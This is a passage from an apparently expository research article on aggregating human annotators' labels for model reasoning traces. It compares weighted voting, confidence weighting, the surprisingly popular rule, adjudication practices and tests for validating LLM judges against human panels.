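| Ai and colleagues | Predicting who leaves a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | – |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Relevance of a text | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Toxic comments | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Accuracy of summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weights that assume independence changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +3 points. Kohli attributes the loss on MNLI to correlated errors, which can make the method misestimate the judges' reliability. He also tried weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with reference labels, which raised the MNLI score only to 72.2%. That is a weak test of weighting, because the nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights that close, the three best judges could never outvote the four worst, so the weights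 could only break ties, which occurred in 11 of 1,000 items.

Modelling the shared errors gave the largest gains, seven or eight points over the independent weights. In the simpler version of Balasubramanian and colleagues' model, judges' tendency to vote together doesn't depend on the true label, and the best rule is still a weighted vote with adjusted weights. In the fuller version, which the table shows, the pattern of agreement can depend on the true label, so particular pairs of votes also count as evidence. These results are at odds with Kohli's conclusion that, given the correlation, a better voting rule could recover little. But his own attempt to use the correlations, by choosing weights to reduce shared error, was unstable. It helped when judges compared two answers but did worse than a plain vote when they chose an explanation.

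A small human panel can't copy the more successful approach. Balasubramanian's team had six judges and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items for estimation. With three annotators and two labels, the votes give only seven independent proportions. Dawid and Skene's model needs all seven to estimate its own parameters, so none are left for estimating shared errors.

Newer methods need less data but do not remove this limit. *AGORA* (2026) combines LLM judges' ratings on several qualities at once and reports that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. It also warns, in its impact statement, that the combined ratings inherit any bias all the judges share.

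No published study appears to compare these rules on human labels of reasoning traces. Projects that collect such labels mostly use a plain vote. *AlphaDiana* (2026), for example, had three people sort parts of traces into six roles and required at least two votes for a label. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% of the time, so there was room for a better rule. But only 56 parts had labels from all three people, far too few to estimate 30 error rates for each person.

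### Items with known labels

A team can avoid most of these problems by mixing in steps whose labels it already knows and measuring each annotator against those labels instead of against the other annotators. With ten known bad conversions, the team would have seen right away that Ben and Cora miss such errors, and that they miss the same ones.

The known items must include the kinds of mistakes that matter. If all the planted errors were in multiplications, Ben and Cora would have earned perfect scores. There must also be many known items. An annotator who scores 80% on 25 items could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 61% to 91%, which gives weights from 0.4 to 2.3. With 100 items, the range of accuracy is about 71% to 87%. If the team wants to know how often an annotator misses errors, only the wrong steps count towards the 25 or 100 items.

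Testing annotators on traces with known labels is slow. Kamoi and colleagues' annotators needed six minutes per response, so 100 known responses would take each annotator ten hours before any new labelling. Planted errors are the easiest source of known labels, though they may not resemble natural ones. Experts have to label natural errors in hard problems, and labelling the causal influence of a single step can take hundreds of runs of the model. For step roles, known items show only how closely an annotator agrees with an expert.

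If a team has only a few dozen items with known answers, it can use them to find careless annotators and shared blind spots, and still count votes equally. Equal weights are reasonable when annotators are similar. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain majority vote did better than Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

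### Weighting by confidence

An annotator's reliability varies from step to step, and the annotator may partly sense when it is low. If people who said they were 90% sure were right 90% of the time, their confidence would give the ideal weight for each vote.

The psychologist Asher Koriat tested a simple form of this idea in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). People answered two-option questions alone and stated their confidence. Koriat adjusted for differences in people's general confidence, paired participants who never met, and took the more confident answer from each pair. When 38 people looked for an odd item in briefly shown displays, the better member of each pair was right 67.8% of the time, and the more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time.

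He then analysed judgements about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, with many pairs chosen because they mislead people. Accuracy now depended on whether most participants had the right answer:

| | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | about 79% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

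Koriat concludes that confidence follows consensus rather than correctness. People draw on a shared stock of cues, and they feel sure when the cues that come to mind all support the same answer. If most of the cues are misleading, the people who feel surest are usually wrong. In his example, two people name the capital of Australia, and the more confident one is more likely to say Sydney than Canberra. Koriat (2015) calls this the amplification hypothesis in a later paper, *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

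From these figures, choosing the more confident answer gains 3.4 points on ordinary items and loses 6.7 on misleading ones, so it raises overall accuracy if fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. Most trace-labelling tasks probably meet that condition. But the losses fall on the steps that a majority vote already gets wrong. For example, if a step begins with "Wait" and then checks nothing, annotators could easily agree with confidence that it is a check. Using confidence to choose which steps to recheck is safer than using it to weight votes, provided the team also rechecks some of the steps that everyone felt sure about.

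### The surprisingly popular answer

Votes and confidence cannot always reveal the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite right answers. They propose asking each person to give an answer and predict how many others will give it. The team then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

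Suppose 65% of annotators say a step is correct, but on average they predicted that 80% would. That leaves "wrong" with 35% of the votes, compared with a predicted 20%. The rule picks "wrong" because it got more votes than predicted, even though most annotators voted "correct".

To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of annotators would approve the step if it were correct, and 65% would approve it if it contained a subtle error. The annotators know both figures but not whether the step is correct, so their predictions lie between 65% and 90%. The actual vote must therefore be below the average prediction if the step is wrong and above it if the step is correct. An average prediction of 80% fits ideal annotators who initially thought the step had a 66% chance of being correct. Those who then noticed a problem would predict 74% approval, and the others would predict 83%.

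The proof assumes a very large panel whose members:

- share the same background knowledge and each receive one independent piece of evidence
- know how likely each piece of evidence is under either answer
- combine the two correctly, both when they vote and when they predict the votes of others

People who find the prediction too hard and say 50% do little harm, because their predictions only pull the result back towards the majority. With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the researchers use a more complicated formula and a further assumption.

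They tested the rule on 490 two-option items about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the higher average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

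The choice of questions favoured the rule to some extent. Every question about capitals asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which encourages people to make the same mistake. The team chose about half of the general knowledge questions from those that most people had got wrong in pilot studies. Majorities are probably wrong less often about ordinary traces, so the gain would be smaller.

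The art prices are the closest parallel to trace labels. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, so most people guessed low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. Annotators also know that most steps are correct, so a majority vote may miss a real error for the same reason.

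Ai and colleagues found that the rule did worse than a plain vote for simulated voters, at 79.9% against 85.1% on two-option questions. They calculated the voters' predictions from how often the voters agreed, rather than asking anyone for them. Each simulated voter was equally accurate on every question, so the simulation had no misleading questions. The result shows that the rule can reduce accuracy when majorities are already trustworthy, but it has little bearing on human annotators who share a blind spot.

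Panel size is a bigger obstacle. Each item in Prelec's studies had at least 12 respondents, whereas trace projects typically have two to five annotators per item. In the example with 90% and 65% approval, five ideal annotators using the rule would catch 88% of the wrong steps, compared with 24% for a majority vote. But they would also reject 41% of the correct steps, because a single objection is enough to make "wrong" surprisingly popular. With 100 annotators, the rule would be right more than 99% of the time for both correct and wrong steps.

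The rule also works only if at least a minority of annotators noticed the error and the vote differs from what it would have been without the error. It could not have corrected the vote on the question about the glasses in Levy and colleagues' experiment, because the trace gave none of the 80 readers the information they needed.

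## Discussion, adjudication and discarded cases

A vote treats the annotators' first labels as final. Many projects instead hold a discussion among the annotators who disagreed, bring in someone else to decide, or discard the disputed trace.

Two annotators who choose between two labels, are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will disagree on 32% of steps. The team can then:

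- discard the disputed steps, which leaves about two thirds of the steps, with 94% of their labels right
- let a third annotator of the same accuracy decide, which keeps every step, with 90% right
- have the two annotators talk, which keeps every step, with anything from 64% to 96% right, depending on how often the one who is right wins the argument

The finished dataset contains no disagreement in any of these cases, and the steps that both annotators got wrong keep their wrong labels.

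### Adding annotators until three agree

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, each labelled with its first wrong step or as free of errors. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, stopping once three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed.

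The table shows how often the first three experts settled the label.

| Problems | Traces with an error | Traces without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the traces the team kept. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of those, or about 46% of all the original traces.

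In every trace the rule discards, most experts found an error but could not agree on the step. A trace is discarded when no answer gets more than two of the five votes, so at most two experts can have voted "no error" and at least three must have found one. With these traces added back, the first three experts agreed on the step in about a third of the traces that most experts thought faulty, compared with 54% when they are left out.

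A pilot by Yeadon and colleagues on 18 physics traces also found that locating an error is harder than detecting one. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step and 64.3% to within one step. Annotators disagreed most about how to treat ideas the model tried and then dropped, so the team's final rule covers them.

Discarding a case is defensible when five experts cannot agree on it, because there is no trustworthy label to score a model against. But a model's ProcessBench score then covers only errors that experts can locate consistently, and it would probably be lower on the discarded cases.

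Zheng and colleagues also discarded a few solutions, under 1%, that the experts had judged free of errors although the final answer was wrong. Unless the answer key was wrong, at least three experts agreed on each of these solutions and were all mistaken. They had the reference answers, so they could have known that something was wrong. When a trace reaches the right answer, comparing it with the reference answer doesn't reveal errors in the reasoning, so an error that three experts overlook stays in the dataset.

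Some teams seek out hard cases instead. Pham and colleagues chose test traces on which LLM judges disagreed, so that models would not soon get everything right. Their human annotators still reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether the sources supported a step, which suggests that people can agree on cases where LLM judges don't. However, the annotators first screened the traces for suitability and may have removed some difficult ones.

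### Talking it over

For *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,595 traces on science and logic, three annotators each marked the first wrong step and explained the error. If they did not all agree, each saw the others' conflicting labels and reasons, and either accepted them or wrote a rebuttal. If they still disagreed, they read the rebuttals and could change their labels once more. The team kept any label with at least two votes. They discarded about 15% of traces, including some with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error.

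The discard rate is half that of ProcessBench, but the rule is more lenient, since two votes are enough and annotators have two chances to change their minds. By the end, all three annotators agreed on between 72.0% and 92.1% of the kept traces, depending on the subject. The published total, 76.4%, does not match the subject figures, which average about 81%. Sun and colleagues treat this unanimity as a sign of quality, but the final labels are not three independent judgements, because an annotator may have switched after hearing a good argument or after being outnumbered.

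Discussion should work best for errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm. An annotator who overlooked 9 × 6 = 56 will change their label for a good reason once a colleague points it out. Geiger's students and the proof judges of Dekoninck's team disagreed mostly because someone had missed something. When annotators disagree about whether a sentence is a plan or a piece of reasoning, neither can point to anything so easy to confirm, so the more persistent one may win.

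Fan and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion. Two experts labelled each agent run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They then discussed the steps they disagreed on, roughly 930 of 8,509, until they agreed. Measuring agreement first is better, but the experts' first labels were not fully independent either, because both could see labels from three LLMs. Fan's team had added the LLM labels after finding in pilot studies that complex tasks made annotators less consistent.

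The final human labels matched those of the three LLMs only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, and Fan and colleagues infer that the experts kept their independence. The figures rule out wholesale copying, but experts who followed the models only when unsure could also have produced them. Counting how often both experts repeated a mistake that all three models made on the same step would be more informative, as would having experts label some runs without the models' help.

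A project can keep both the first labels and the final ones. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models recognise risks in agents' behaviour, records each annotator's original label separately from the outcome of adjudication. Its team dropped only 8 of 251 items. Agreement on the other 243 was 77.1%, and it would have been at least 74.6% with the dropped items included.

### Who breaks the tie

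An adjudicator who knows which label helps the project can favour it without meaning to. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, for example, the researchers inserted errors into traces and labelled whether the model had ignored the error, corrected it openly, or carried it through to a wrong answer. Two annotators checked 500 of these labels and disagreed on 13. The researchers kept their original label in 12 of those cases and left out the thirteenth.

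With these tie-breaks, the human labels matched the researchers' labels on 76.0% of items. The paper reports that leaving out the disputed items gives 75.4%. Breaking the 12 ties the other way would have given about 73.5%. The effect is small because the annotators seldom disagreed. If they had disagreed on 100 of the 500 items, the same policy could have moved the result from about 60% to about 80%. Yeadon and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding from the adjudicator which side had proposed each label.

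The larger problem in this study is that the annotators' joint labels contradicted about a quarter of the researchers' labels, even though the annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of items. No tie-break could fix this. In 86 cases, the original label was "self-correction" and both annotators chose "silent bypass". For "self-correction", the annotators' instructions required some sign that the model had noticed the error, whereas the LLM judge's prompt also counted a model that simply continued calculating with the right number. Each set of labels may therefore be consistent with its own definition.

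### Showing annotators a model's reasons

In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) tested how seeing an LLM's reasons, but not its label, affects annotators' labels. The items were 500 utterances from conversations, not reasoning traces. Annotators judged the sentiment of the utterances and whether the utterances expressed an opinion. They first labelled every item alone, then read the model's explanation for each one and could revise their answer.

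Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion, although annotators revised only 0.74% and 1.05% of their labels. Each revised label can add at most one agreement between any two annotators, so raw agreement on sentiment can have risen by at most about 1.5 percentage points. If the figures are right, nearly all the utterances must have had the same label for so small a change to raise kappa by 0.22, and a pair of annotators must have initially disagreed on only about 8 of the 500.

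Annotators made revisions in both directions, and Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that the revisions would have gone one way if the model were pulling annotators towards its view. But a model that reads one remark as positive and another as negative could pull people in both directions. The study also had no group that looked at the items again without the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge that the explanations could have given annotators a shared bias, and they did not measure accuracy. Until someone does, it is risky to assume that the same procedure would improve trace labels, particularly because people already find models' reasoning persuasive.

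### Changing the definitions

Disagreement sometimes comes from how a codebook turns observations into a label. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, had two annotators classify the style of 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a related model without reasoning training as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. Kappa was only 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other, mostly because one annotator chose "formal" where the other chose "mixed".

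The annotators had also answered three yes-or-no questions about each trace: whether it contained explicit logical language, everyday cues or uncertainty. The researchers applied a fixed rule to those answers to produce new labels. For example, a trace with logical language and no everyday cues became "formal". Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other model. The rise came entirely from the new rule, because nobody read the traces again.

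With 34 traces, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, so the improvement is uncertain. Asking several narrow questions and combining the answers mechanically is still promising, because it separates disagreement about what is in the text from disagreement about what to call it. However, the label now describes explicit wording, so a trace that uses the phrase "in logic" once and otherwise relies on common-sense reasoning counts as a conflict between the two styles, which a thoughtful reader might not accept.

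When a team changes its definitions after seeing where annotators disagreed, its earlier agreement figure no longer describes the final labels. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), two groups of annotators labelled harmful behaviour in traces, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. They then met the authors, refined the definitions and settled the labels by majority vote, so the kappas measure agreement under the old definitions. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) refined its guidelines over three rounds of labelling before three people verified a subset, so its kappa of 0.76 measures agreement under the refined guidelines.

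### Keeping the disagreement

All of these procedures assume that each trace should get one label. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies human label variation, in which people give the same item different but valid labels. If two readings are both reasonable, choosing one discards information. A team can instead publish a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each option.

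A calculation is right or wrong even when annotators disagree about it. If three of ten annotators approve 9 × 6 = 56, a soft label of "30% correct" shows how often people miss the error. It is worth keeping as a measure of difficulty, but not of correctness. The same applies to a step that misquotes the problem.

Whether a reasoning step is correct sometimes depends on the standard applied. Ozeki and colleagues give the example of the inference from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". It is valid in standard formal logic, but most people would reject it in conversation. Unless the codebook specifies which standard to use, two annotators could disagree about the step without either making a mistake.

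The case for keeping annotators' differing labels is strongest when they label a step's role. The midpoint-formula sentence that divided Lee and colleagues' annotators, for example, can be both reasoning and planning. When a category depends on a fine definition, changing that definition can change even the overall findings. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, an LLM judge labelled 15,336 continuations in which the inserted error had not led to a wrong answer. The share it labelled "silent bypass" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions.

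A team can settle a disagreement about causal influence, like one about a calculation, by checking. Once it has defined influence, it can run an experiment on the model. The disagreement itself shows only how the trace looks to readers.

Soft labels also need larger panels than most trace projects have. If two of three annotators call a step a plan, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The share also depends on who is asked. Chen and colleagues compared 15 items that four groups of annotators had labelled, and found identical shares in only 2.2% of comparisons, though the options ranked in the same order by share in 43.3%. The 2.2% figure exaggerates how much the groups differ. One group had 100 people per item and two of the others had only four or five, so exact matches would be rare even if everyone came from the same population.

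Methods that rely on correct steps may not work when the target is a spread of opinion. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had a model predict how people's ratings of sarcasm would be distributed. The model wrote ten traces per item, an LLM judge scored every step, and the team kept the prediction from the best-scoring trace. This kind of selection helps in mathematics, but here the average distance from the human ratings was 1.01, against 1.00 for a single trace and 0.91 for an average of all ten predictions. Picking the best prediction in hindsight would have given 0.51, so there were good predictions that selection by step score missed. A stronger judge might do better. A trace about sarcasm may also contain no false steps and still predict people's reactions badly.

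### Using a human panel to approve an LLM judge

Once a panel has labelled a sample, a team may want an LLM to label the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether that is justified. It needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare how well the LLM and the absent annotator match the remaining people.
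3. Calculate how often the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the LLM.
4. Count a win for the LLM if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin.
5. Repeat for every annotator. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the lower cost of LLM labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They tried six LLMs on ten datasets, none made up of reasoning traces. At least one LLM passed the test on nine of the datasets.

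They also prove that, for labels in categories, an LLM that always predicts the panel's majority vote gets the best possible score, so the ideal judge repeats any error the whole panel shares. Suppose three annotators label 100 steps correctly except for ten faulty unit conversions, which they all approve. An LLM that makes the same ten mistakes gets a perfect score. A second LLM that labels every step correctly scores at least as well as each annotator on only 90 steps, while each annotator scores at least as well as it on all 100. The second LLM passes with the margin for experts but fails with either of the smaller margins. A team choosing between the two LLMs by score would pick the less accurate one.

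A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the LLM's and checks whether chance-corrected agreement falls by more than a set margin. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in simulations an LLM that labelled at random began to pass when it was below 0.1.

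One of their datasets, a set of images, had independent reference labels. Eight of the nine LLM set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test can track accuracy well when people are mostly right, as they were here (94%). Omar and colleagues say that every test that relies on human labels is limited by the possibility that the humans and the LLM share a bias.

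Both tests are meant for tasks without a known right answer. A team that wants an LLM to find calculation errors can plant some and score the LLM and the annotators directly. For judgements of causal influence, a panel's approval could be very weak evidence that the LLM is right. In the experiment by Levy's team, an LLM that always picked the readers' most popular step would have scored perfectly on the alternative annotator test but been right on 40% of the questions.
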